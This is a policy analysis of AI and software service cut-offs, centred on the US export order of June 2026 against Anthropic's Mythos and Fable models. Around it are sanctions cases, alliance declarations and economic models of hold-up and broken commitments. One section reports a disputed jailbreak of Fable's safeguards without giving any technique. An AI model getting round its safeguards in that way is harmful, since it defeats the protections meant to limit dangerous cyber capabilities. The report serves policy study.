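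SAP India argued that it could not provide the service without its German parent. Its lawyer told the court that officials would end up in a German jail if the company resumed the service, according to Outlook Business' *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*. Nayara answered that it had signed with an Indian company and that EU sanctions did not bind that company. The case was still open in March 2026, when Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP* described both sides' arguments.

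The comparison is unusually useful because the customer, the sanction and the court were the same. It suggests that where the parent company is based matters more than the nationality of the subsidiary that signed the contract. But two cases can't establish this, and the companies withheld different things. Microsoft had shut down services in daily use, while SAP had stopped maintaining software that Nayara could apparently still run, so the judge may have seen less urgency in the SAP case.

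The loss of Microsoft's services seems to have done little lasting damage. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that, after the services returned, Nayara said its business had continued without disruption and its data was intact. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier alarm, though a company has reasons to sound more worried before a hearing than after it. The refinery did cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025) reports that Nayara's operations and sales were recovering by late September with help from the Indian government.

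### Trade bargaining and company policy

In May 2025 the United States cut China off from chip-design software by requiring licences for sales, in retaliation for Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, the minerals used in products such as wind turbines and aircraft. The three largest suppliers were Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany. Officials gave them unusually little detail about what they could still sell.

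Hawkins reports in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal* that the United States dropped the licence requirement in early July, under a trade deal in which China promised faster approval of mineral exports. Siemens restored full access, and the other two companies began restoring theirs. A former State Department adviser told Hawkins that keeping the restriction would have dealt a "decisive blow" to the schedule for Huawei's next chips. China got the software back because it controlled something the United States needed, and few recipients of AI could bargain this way.

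Companies also cut customers off without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in The Guardian about the surveillance of Palestinians. Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft is not a government and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Washington, a close ally of Israel, had not asked for this. A treaty that bound only the provider state would not have prevented the cutoff, so a guarantee of access would need to bind the company as well.

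The main AI cases before 2026 were of this kind too. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their API access from 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many developers there had been using the API anyway. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate, so a business in Singapore could lose access because of its Chinese parent.

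Amsterdam Trade Bank and Nayara were also cut off because of their ownership. A government that relies on a national AI company for access to AI should therefore look carefully at who owns the company's shares.

### What the cases have in common

| Customer and date | Who ended the service | Ground | Notice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, 2019 | GitHub | US sanctions | None reported | Iran by licence in 2021, Syria after sanctions relief, Crimea only in part |
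| Adobe users in Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe | Its reading of a US order | About three weeks | By licence, within weeks |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Microsoft and others | US sanctions | Amazon gave some, Microsoft none reported | Records only, by court order |
| Russian companies, 2024 | Microsoft and others | EU software ban | About three months | None reported |
| OpenAI users in China, 2024 | OpenAI | Company policy | About two weeks | None reported |
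| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed | US sanctions | Unclear | He changed provider |
| Chip designers in China, 2025 | US government | Export control | None reported | Trade deal, within about two months |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | None reported | Within days, before a hearing |
| Nayara, 2025 | SAP | EU sanctions | None reported | Still in court in March 2026 |
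| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Company policy | Unclear | None reported |
| Companies under Chinese ownership, 2025 | Anthropic | Company policy | None reported | None reported |

Companies may over-comply, refusing customers they could legally serve, because breaking the law risks fines or prosecution, while refusing a customer usually loses only that customer's fees. Over-compliance is hard for outsiders to prove because companies rarely publish their legal advice. If a company restores service without a change in the law, as Microsoft did for Nayara, that may be a sign of over-compliance, but Microsoft may have had reasons it did not give.

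Companies may not offer a service even when their government allows it. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) called on companies to offer Iranians personal communications tools that American rules already allowed them to sell. A provider state's promise never to forbid supply therefore doesn't guarantee that its companies will provide the service.

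The amount of notice given before a cutoff seems to depend mostly on the type of measure. A ban on a category of product, such as the EU's software ban, tends to come with a transition period because lawmakers know that many customers rely on the product. An asset freeze on a named company usually takes effect at once, so that the company can't move its money first. A state that wants time to prepare would therefore do well to ask for a minimum notice period that also covers sanctions on individual organisations.

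No judge in these cases ordered a provider to resume normal service to a customer under sanctions. The Dutch judge secured records for trustees, and Microsoft restored service in the Delhi case before any ruling. Most customers who regained a service did so because the provider state granted a licence, relaxed its sanctions or made a deal. This is worrying for a recipient state, because the government that caused the cut-off would usually also decide when it ended.

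### How much does this record say about the risk?

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often cut-offs happen. Newspapers report a suspension, especially if someone sues, but not the many contracts that companies renew every year. The restrictions that covered a whole country, or most of its businesses, applied to seven of the 193 members of the United Nations: Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea, Venezuela, Russia and China. All seven were already under American sanctions or export controls. Most countries have never lost a whole class of digital services this way.

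A rough calculation shows how far this record could reassure a friendly state. If 40 states on good terms with Washington relied on American software from 2019 to 2025 and none suffered a country-wide cut-off, that would make 280 country-years without one. A standard rule of thumb then gives an upper limit on the yearly risk of about 3/280, or 1.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Over a ten-year guarantee, the limit is roughly 10 percent, which is not an estimate of the actual risk.

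But the calculation assumes that each country's risk is independent of the others', and a single decision in Washington could affect all 40 at once. Seven years without such a decision count as only seven observations, which is very weak evidence about how likely one is. The upper limit on that risk rises to about 35 percent a year (1 − 0.05^(1/7)).

The record is also incomplete. Newspapers may never report that a small firm lost its account, and some government orders to providers are confidential. When a customer gives in to a threat to cut it off, nobody counts the case because the customer keeps its service.

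Cut-offs of e-mail and office software may be a poor guide to frontier AI. Khan and Nayara found other e-mail services quickly, whereas few companies could replace a leading AI model. Provider states also have stronger security reasons to restrict frontier models than to restrict Photoshop. But nearly all the customers in these cases seem to have had ordinary commercial contracts, with no promise from the provider's government, so the cases don't show how well such a promise would have held.

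The cases from 2019 to 2025 alone would have given forecasters little reason to expect the US order to Anthropic in June 2026, which also affected US allies.

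## What happened when the United States restricted frontier models in 2026?

For two months before the June order, Anthropic itself decided who could use its most capable model. In April it released Claude Mythos to a very small group of companies and institutions, warning that wider distribution would be too risky because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, received this version, called Mythos Preview. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers had a similar tool.

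By early June, Anthropic said it had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to the model, and that some of these organisations run power, water, health and communications services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The European Union was still asking for access to study the model's implications.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public that was blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The company had some reason to think it could sell Fable freely. President Trump had recently signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and explicitly created no licensing regime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. But Anthropic's relations with the government were poor. Earlier in the year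 it had clashed with the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses of its technology, and the administration had declared it a supply-chain risk.

### The order of 12 June and the shutdown

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm New York time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before supplying either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. He made no exception for allies. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard.

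Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. American customers lost access only as a side effect. Their loss probably helped the foreigners, since it gave American businesses a reason to want the models back too. Foreigners may not have that help next time. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality, and a provider with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

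The security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, both American, told reporters that they could still use Mythos Preview. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Constantin concludes that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access. It is unclear how many other foreign testers lost it.

| Users | Model | After 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| General customers in all countries | Fable 5 | Lost access that evening, and Anthropic began restoring it on 1 July |
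| More than 100 US companies and institutions | Mythos 5 | Could resume from 28 June |
| Dragos and Cisco | Mythos Preview | Kept access |
| ENISA | A version of Mythos | Lost access, date of return unclear |
| Customers of Anthropic's other models | Older Claude models | Kept access |

The last row matters for judging the damage, because most businesses could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's model the same evening and get somewhat worse answers. Organisations using Mythos to find their own security flaws had a harder time replacing it, because they used it for its advantage over other models.

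### Why did the government do it?

Most accounts of the government's reasons come from people with an interest in the dispute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It complained that it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the technique exposed a small number of minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities.

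David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly Trump's AI czar, gave a different account on X. He wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak, and that the administration was "bewildered" by the refusal and wanted Fable back on sale as soon as possible. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

Amazon may have prompted the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon researchers had found weaknesses in the model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Amazon, including its chief executive, had been in contact with the government about them before the order. Amazon said only that governments often consult it on security risks.

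Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic, last valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier and would not have wanted investors to think its flagship product was unsafe. Sacks was defending an administration that had already tried to ban the company's technology from government use. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the report that prompted the order, and even Anthropic could only say which report it believed that was. Kessler later testified that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, but that doesn't settle the dispute either.

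Anthropic conceded that no provider can currently make a model's safeguards perfect and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It therefore argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every provider. But an official could conclude from the same facts that a company should not sell a model with Mythos's underlying abilities to hundreds of millions of people while its safeguards can fail. Which conclusion is right depends on how much Fable adds to what attackers can already do with other models, and the two sides seem to have disagreed about that.

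A ban on foreign users is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since Americans can use the same jailbreak. Perhaps the officials worried mainly about foreign intelligence services, as the laws Lutnick cited suggest. Or export law may have been the fastest legal tool they had.

No foreign customer seems to have done anything to cause the June cut-off. Iran, Russia and Nayara had lost services because of who they were, who owned them or what their governments had done, but in June the alleged fault was in the product. A guarantee that let the provider state withdraw access only when the recipient broke the rules would have forbidden the June order, so a provider state might refuse to sign it. A workable agreement would probably need a separate rule for a model that turns out to be unsafe, with some obligation to supply a substitute in the meantime.

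### How the controls came off

The government restored access to Americans first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" US organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced it would begin restoring access on 1 July. Ordinary customers had been without Fable for 19 days.

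In return, Anthropic made three commitments, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express (2026). The company would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The reference to future models matters most for people abroad, because it gave officials a say in models that did not yet exist, and foreign governments had no part in the arrangement. Lutnick did not say whether officials could veto a release.

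### How allies responded

President Macron of France and Prime Minister Carney of Canada criticised the order and called for less reliance on American technology, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. The European Commission was more guarded, saying that it was assessing Anthropic's statement and that the events underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that Washington would not use this leverage. He had a commercial reason to say this, since Cohere sells an alternative to American models. The European AI Forum, an industry group, went further in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), demanding an immediate summit on AI sovereignty.

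The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, happened to be meeting in Evian, France, three days after the order. Several delegations raised the idea of access for "trusted partners" at the opening dinner on 15 June, mainly with Lutnick. Three diplomats described the talks to Reuters anonymously. One said the partners could be countries or companies, which suggests that the idea was still at an early stage. The White House confirmed only that it had open communication with its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

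"Trusted partner" status would have helped the countries that received it, but it would not have guaranteed them access. The United States would have chosen the partners and could presumably have changed its mind about them. Most countries would also have lacked access to frontier models by default. Before 12 June, a customer in Canada or Japan needed no special status to use Fable.

India sought something closer to a guarantee. Patel (2026) reported in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* that Indian officials in Washington later that month raised the concern that sudden export restrictions could disrupt access to AI systems after their release. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, then told journalists that the Americans had assured India that access to AI technologies,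 once provided, would not be cut off.

He said this on 25 June, when Fable had been off for 13 days in India and everywhere else, so the assurance can only have been about the future. The public also heard it from an official of the country receiving it, who had an interest in announcing good news. The words "once provided" leave the United States free to withhold the next model, and withholding new models became the more common kind of restriction over the following months.

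### Control before release

On 26 June, the day the government cleared Mythos 5 for trusted American organisations, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, initially only to vetted partners. It had discussed the launch with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he did not like the government picking the customers.

In July the government's role appeared to become more regular. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that officials now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, through which it distributes Mythos, and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The government's own scheme is called Gold Eagle. CNBC cited two unnamed people, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true in a sense, because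 a company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best products for nearly three weeks may readily agree to take part.

European governments were frustrated by then, partly because American policy kept changing. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington as swinging between export controls and wider access for allies. NATO's leaders were about to meet in Ankara, but the official programme barely mentioned the subject.

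The United Kingdom was better placed than most allies because its AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing American models before their release and was one of the few foreign bodies to evaluate Mythos early. But on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to AISI first, although American bodies had received it for testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release. His letter appears in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

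Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico linked the request to the models the companies launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller members of OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

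A senior US official defended the request by saying that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, before its public release in early September. The American review may have come first in that case. If so, the policy may be only a delay of a few days or weeks. But even a short delay can defeat the purpose of early testing if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

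The British government played the matter down. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week, proposing that AISI take a leading role in international AI safety, and he would have gained little from a public quarrel with Washington. In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph story summarised in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC also attributes AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 to the White House request. Anthropic had given no explanation, so it is uncertain whether the company acted on the White House's wishes or for its own reasons.

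The reversal covered safety testing by one government institute. It did not necessarily give British banks or hospitals the use of Mythos 5.1.

### What the Pax Silica texts promise

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. A promise of access would fit naturally within it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that one of the group's stated aims is to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy institute, counted 25 signatories by August.

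The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU on 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable to Europeans (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU may have been hedging, though signing looks inconsistent with its talk of sovereignty. It had just unveiled a package of laws meant partly to stop foreign suppliers from holding a "kill switch" over sensitive public systems, but it still needs American chips and models until it has alternatives.

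Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, argues against the European approach. He told the Financial Times that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to duplicate investments, according to Brussels Report (2026). He has a point about waste, since few countries could build a competitive frontier model at any price. But he is asking allies to forgo their own capacity and rely on partners, which is close to the exchange in the treaty proposals. His argument is persuasive only if those partners keep supplying them.

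At a summit that June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. They agreed to explore joint exports of AI systems and to expand access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Neither commitment obliges anyone to continue a particular supply of AI systems or computing power.

The most recent text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, and Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). All the signatories had seen what happened in June, so they had a chance to ask for protection against a repeat.

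The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full, does not guarantee access. It mentions access once, in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". A preamble explains why the parties are signing and normally creates no duties. The signatories do not undertake to supply anything, give notice before stopping, consult each other about export controls or submit disputes to anyone.

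The main part of the declaration defines two things that the signatories agree to protect. The first is sensitive technologies, including those whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could endanger a participant's security. A government could cite this definition to justify restricting a frontier model. The second is critical infrastructure, including digital platforms whose "disruption" or "degradation" would cause significant harm. An ally might argue that a cut-off is such a disruption, but the definition covers the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, and the ally would have nobody to bring the argument to.

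A recipient could find a little more support elsewhere in the preamble. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted capabilities in all the participating countries and address economic coercion. They probably had China in mind but did not limit the wording to China. They also resolved to set up working groups, including proposed groups on supply-chain cooperation and on the security and resilience of AI. These groups could in principle draft rules on notice and continuity.

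Singapore soon had a reason for doubt. The Commerce Department released its new chip rule one day after Singapore signed, and membership of the group did not exempt the country from the added licence requirement. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) lists Singapore among the five countries affected.

The same rule, which was meant to hinder Chinese AI developers, shows how losing computing power can affect a developer. In guidance of 1 December, the department gave some data centres that already serve such companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

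### Can Washington cut off close allies, or would it cost too much?

A pessimistic government could take June 2026 as proof that the United States can cut off its closest allies from frontier models within hours. No one disputes that Washington did so with one letter, gave no reasons, made no exceptions, and put American companies first when it relented. It could do so again unless a court or Congress removes that power.

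Access came back within three weeks, but there is little direct evidence for the optimistic view that the administration withdrew the controls because they were doing too much damage. The order did hurt an American company preparing to go public, anger the G7 days before a summit and strengthen the European case for buying elsewhere, at a time when the administration was promoting American AI exports. But Lutnick said he withdrew the controls because of Anthropic's undertakings, and Sacks had said from the first weekend that the administration wanted Fable back on sale once Anthropic fixed the problem. If Sacks was right, the controls would have ended at about the same time without any allied protest.

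The British reversal in October is better evidence for the optimist, since the reported cause was lobbying by an ally. But the UK had a testing institute that American companies value and a minister with a specific request, and a smaller customer country might have neither.

The June order can be added to the previous section's record. If it counts as the only decision to cut off friendly countries in general in the eight years from 2019 to 2026, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly risk is about 0.3 to 53 percent. Such a wide range is nearly useless for planning. The earlier years may not even be relevant, because the new models of 2026, by Stanciuc's account, find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists.

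In June the US government took away a model that people were already using, and customers, companies and heads of government all objected at once. From late June onwards it mostly influenced who received a model in the first place. This provokes much less opposition, because nobody has built anything on a model they have never had. The objections may therefore have made officials more reluctant to withdraw models and more inclined to hold them back, in which case the optimist and the pessimist would each be partly right.

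For a recipient, the difference matters less over time. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the June order, and at first did not supply the new model to any organisation outside the United States. Even a state with guaranteed access to Mythos 5 would then have been one version behind, with no right to the new model. An assurance like the one India reported would not have helped, because it applies only to access that the United States has already provided.

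## Why might a sincere promise of access not be believed?

The American officials who assured India in June 2026 that its access to AI would continue may well have meant it. India could believe they were sincere and still doubt that the promise would be kept, because other officials may have replaced them by the time keeping it requires a sacrifice. Economists studied one part of this problem when they asked why firms often buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them, and political scientists studied the other when they asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

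### How reliance gives a supplier leverage

*Hold-up* means using a partner's costly reliance on a relationship to extract better terms after signing a contract. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) contains an example about a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the daily costs of $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. The best offer from anyone else at that site is $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can plead hard times and cut the payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to look for another customer.

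The press owner can exploit the publisher too. A newspaper that misses tonight's edition loses a lot of money, so the owner can allege a breakdown or high repair bills and demand a higher fee. Even an illegal threat to remove the press works, because the newspaper can't wait for a court to rule. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. Printing a book is less urgent, and a press anywhere in the country can do it.

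How well a state can withstand losing access to foreign AI depends on what it uses the AI for. A state that uses a model to translate old archives can wait while it looks for another supplier. But if its hospitals or tax offices run on the model, a stoppage of a few days may force it to give in.

Competition among providers before signing protects a buyer less than it seems to. Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics* that a buyer may have many bidders at first but very few at renewal, once it has made investments that would lose value with another supplier. Some of this investment builds up gradually as staff learn by doing. A government could choose freely among five AI companies this year and find in five years that its software and its employees' habits suit only one of them.

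A careful contract helps, but circumstances can change in ways the parties did not foresee. Klein and colleagues describe a ten-year agreement that General Motors signed in 1919 with Fisher Body, which made car bodies. Fisher needed special stamping machines to make closed metal bodies, so General Motors promised to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher. This protected Fisher but left General Motors with one supplier. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, forbade Fisher to charge General Motors more than other carmakers for similar bodies, and sent disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. Fisher made many more bodies with the same capital, so the fixed margin, which had to cover the cost of that capital, became very generous. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable by 1924 and bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase,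 whose theory of the firm Klein and colleagues had built on, later disputed that Fisher had exploited General Motors' dependence on it. Even so, General Motors had become dissatisfied with a detailed contract about halfway through its term.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain that the owner of an asset keeps every right over it that a contract does not give away. If a publisher wants an extra print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. With API access, the provider has the weights and controls the machines, so the provider or its government decides whatever the agreement leaves open. That could include what to do about a newly found safety flaw, or whether the next model counts as an upgrade or a separate product. A recipient that has the weights on its own machines can make more of these decisions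 itself, at least for the model it already has.

In an agreement, a provider state could promise to interrupt access only in a real emergency. Williamson examines a similar promise, in which a company buys a supplier and promises to interfere only when doing so brings a net benefit. He thinks this cannot work without a reliable arbiter, because the company itself judges whether there is a net benefit and can misreport it. A provider state that decides for itself what counts as an emergency could likewise claim one that doesn't exist.

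Fear of hold-up does harm even if nobody attempts it. Klein and colleagues expect a nervous buyer to pay for standby facilities it would not otherwise want, and to invest less in anything that ties it to one supplier. A recipient state might maintain a mediocre national model, or keep AI out of the services where it would help most. The provider would then sell less, so it also has a reason to want its promise believed.

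### Why a treaty does not solve the problem

Firms have two remedies that states mostly lack. They can go to court, as the trustees of Amsterdam Trade Bank did to get its records from Microsoft, or one firm can buy the other, as General Motors did. A state that relies on the United States for access has no equivalent of a buyout. It can sign a treaty with an arbitration clause, but nobody can force a powerful state to obey the arbitrator.

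A state may have a commitment problem: it cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it may later want to break. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses this problem to explain why states sometimes fight although both would prefer a settlement. In one of its models, two states bargain repeatedly and one is about to become stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to use its extra strength, since that could prevent a war now. But once it is stronger, it will do better by demanding more, and the other state will concede rather than fight. The other state can foresee this, and if it expects to lose enough, it attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

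Neither state in this model is unusually greedy, and each understands the other's motives perfectly. Their distrust comes from their situation, so knowing each other better would not remove it. For AI access, this means a recipient would learn more about a promise's reliability by asking what the people making it, or their successors, will gain from breaking it than by asking whether those people are honest, which would reveal little.

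Fearon's example of Finland in 1939 is probably closer to an AI agreement. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war both wanted to avoid. A frontier AI programme resembles those islands because a state that gives it up weakens its position in later negotiations. A recipient would hardly go to war over this, but it might refuse to sign, or sign and quietly continue its programme.

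Fearon finds that this mechanism leads to war only if the states can't divide the concession into steps that are each too small to change the balance much. In theory, then, a recipient could wind down its programme gradually while the provider delivers access. This may be hard in practice, because a frontier programme that shrinks below a certain size can no longer keep up, which leaves little reason to keep it open.

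### How much risk can a recipient accept?

A simple calculation shows how reliable a promise has to be. Let *A* be the value of access over the life of the agreement, and *B* the value of the state's own programme if it refuses. If the provider cuts the state off unexpectedly, the state falls back to *B* and also loses *S*, which covers the disruption and the cost of rebuilding what it let go. If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, accepting is worth (1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(*B* − *S*) on average, and refusing is worth *B*. Accepting pays only if

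*p* < (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *B* + *S*).

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 6 and *S* is 16. The limit is then 4/20, or 20 percent. After some years of reliance, *S* might grow to 36 because the state has let its engineers go and put the foreign model into more of its services. The limit would then be 4/40, or 10 percent. A promise with a 15 percent risk would have been worth accepting at the start but not after those years, even though the provider had done nothing wrong.

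| Recipient | *A* | *B* | *S* | Highest acceptable chance of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak programme of its own | 10 | 1 | 16 | 36% |
| Serious programme | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20% |
| Serious programme, after years of reliance | 10 | 6 | 36 | 10% |
| Programme almost as valuable as access | 10 | 9 | 16 | 6% |

As the last row shows, a state with a strong programme gains so little from access that it needs an extremely reliable promise before it will agree to restraint. This is a problem for trading access for restraint, because the restraint of such states matters most.

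These percentages cover the whole agreement. Over ten years, a total risk of 20 percent is about 2.2 percent a year, and a total of 10 percent is about 1 percent a year. A government can't tell from the short record of past cut-offs whether the real risk is above or below its limit.

The formula is crude. If a state were cut off in the ninth year, the formula would not count the eight good years before that. A cautious government might also reject a deal that is good on average but could end in disaster.

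In the same example, a provider could extract more from the state once the state relies on it, without cutting anyone off. Before signing, the state would have 10 with access and 6 without it, so it would give up at most 4 to get access. Once it relies on the provider, a cut-off would take it from 10 to −10, so it would give up as much as 20 to prevent one. When *S* has grown to 36, it would give up as much as 40. A provider state could collect part of this in trade concessions or diplomatic support if the recipient took its threat seriously.

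### When does a provider gain by keeping its word?

A provider state also benefits from the relationship, through export earnings, influence and the recipient's restraint, and this benefit is worth *R* in each period. If the state breaks its promise, it makes a one-off gain *G* and the relationship ends. Later benefits matter less to the state and are less certain, so it multiplies the next period's benefit by a weight *d* between 0 and 1, the following period's by *d*², and so on. The future of the relationship is worth *R*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *dR*/(1 − *d*). The promise holds if this is at least as large as *G*.

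If *R* is 2 and *d* is 0.9, the future is worth 18, so the state resists any temptation up to that size. If *d* is only 0.5, the future is worth 2, so a temptation larger than 2 would end the relationship, even though it is just as profitable in each period.

Klein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to firms. They argue that a buyer can make a seller more reliable by paying well above the seller's running costs, because the seller would lose that margin if it broke its promise. A recipient state that bargains a provider down to the lowest possible price may therefore make its own supply less secure.

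A change of government can lower *d*. Suppose an official normally weights next year's benefits at 0.9 but places no value on benefits that arrive after leaving office. If the official sees a 44 percent chance of leaving within the year, *d* falls to about 0.5. The successor may also value the relationship less, or regard the promise as a predecessor's mistake.

A fixed end date creates a similar problem. In the final period the provider has no future business to lose, so it no longer has that reason to keep its word. The recipient knows this and trusts the provider less in the period before, and the doubt can spread back to the beginning. Qatar's chip deal, which runs through 2028, has this weakness unless both sides expect to renew it. Klein and colleagues mention a continuing third party, such as an escrow agent, as one solution.

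A crisis can raise *G*. During a war, the provider state may want the computing power for itself or fear that an enemy will get hold of the model. Suppose *G* is 5 in normal years but jumps to 30 in one year out of fifty, and the future of the relationship is worth about 18. The state will keep its promise in 49 years out of 50, and it can sincerely say it has no plans to break it. Yet the chance of at least one such crisis in ten years is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10). The recipient with a serious programme could barely accept that risk when it signed, and could no longer accept it once years of reliance had lowered its limit to 10 percent.

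A decisive technological lead would be worse, because it could both raise *G* and lower *R*. A state far ahead of all others might gain a lot by keeping its best systems to itself, and it would need its allies' money or support less. If *R* fell from 2 to 0.5, the future would be worth only 4.5, even with *d* still at 0.9. Fearon also points out that repeated dealings can't support a promise if the cheated side might be eliminated, because it could then never retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. A cut-off from AI would rarely eliminate a state, but a recipient that fell far enough behind might no longer have anything the provider wanted.

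### The AI Diffusion Rule

A change of government can quickly alter the terms of access, as it did in 2025. The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule that January, a week before it left office. The rule exempted 18 allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, from its limits on advanced chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). It capped exports to about 120 other countries and banned exports to stated adversaries such as China and Russia. It would also have introduced the first American export controls on model weights. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

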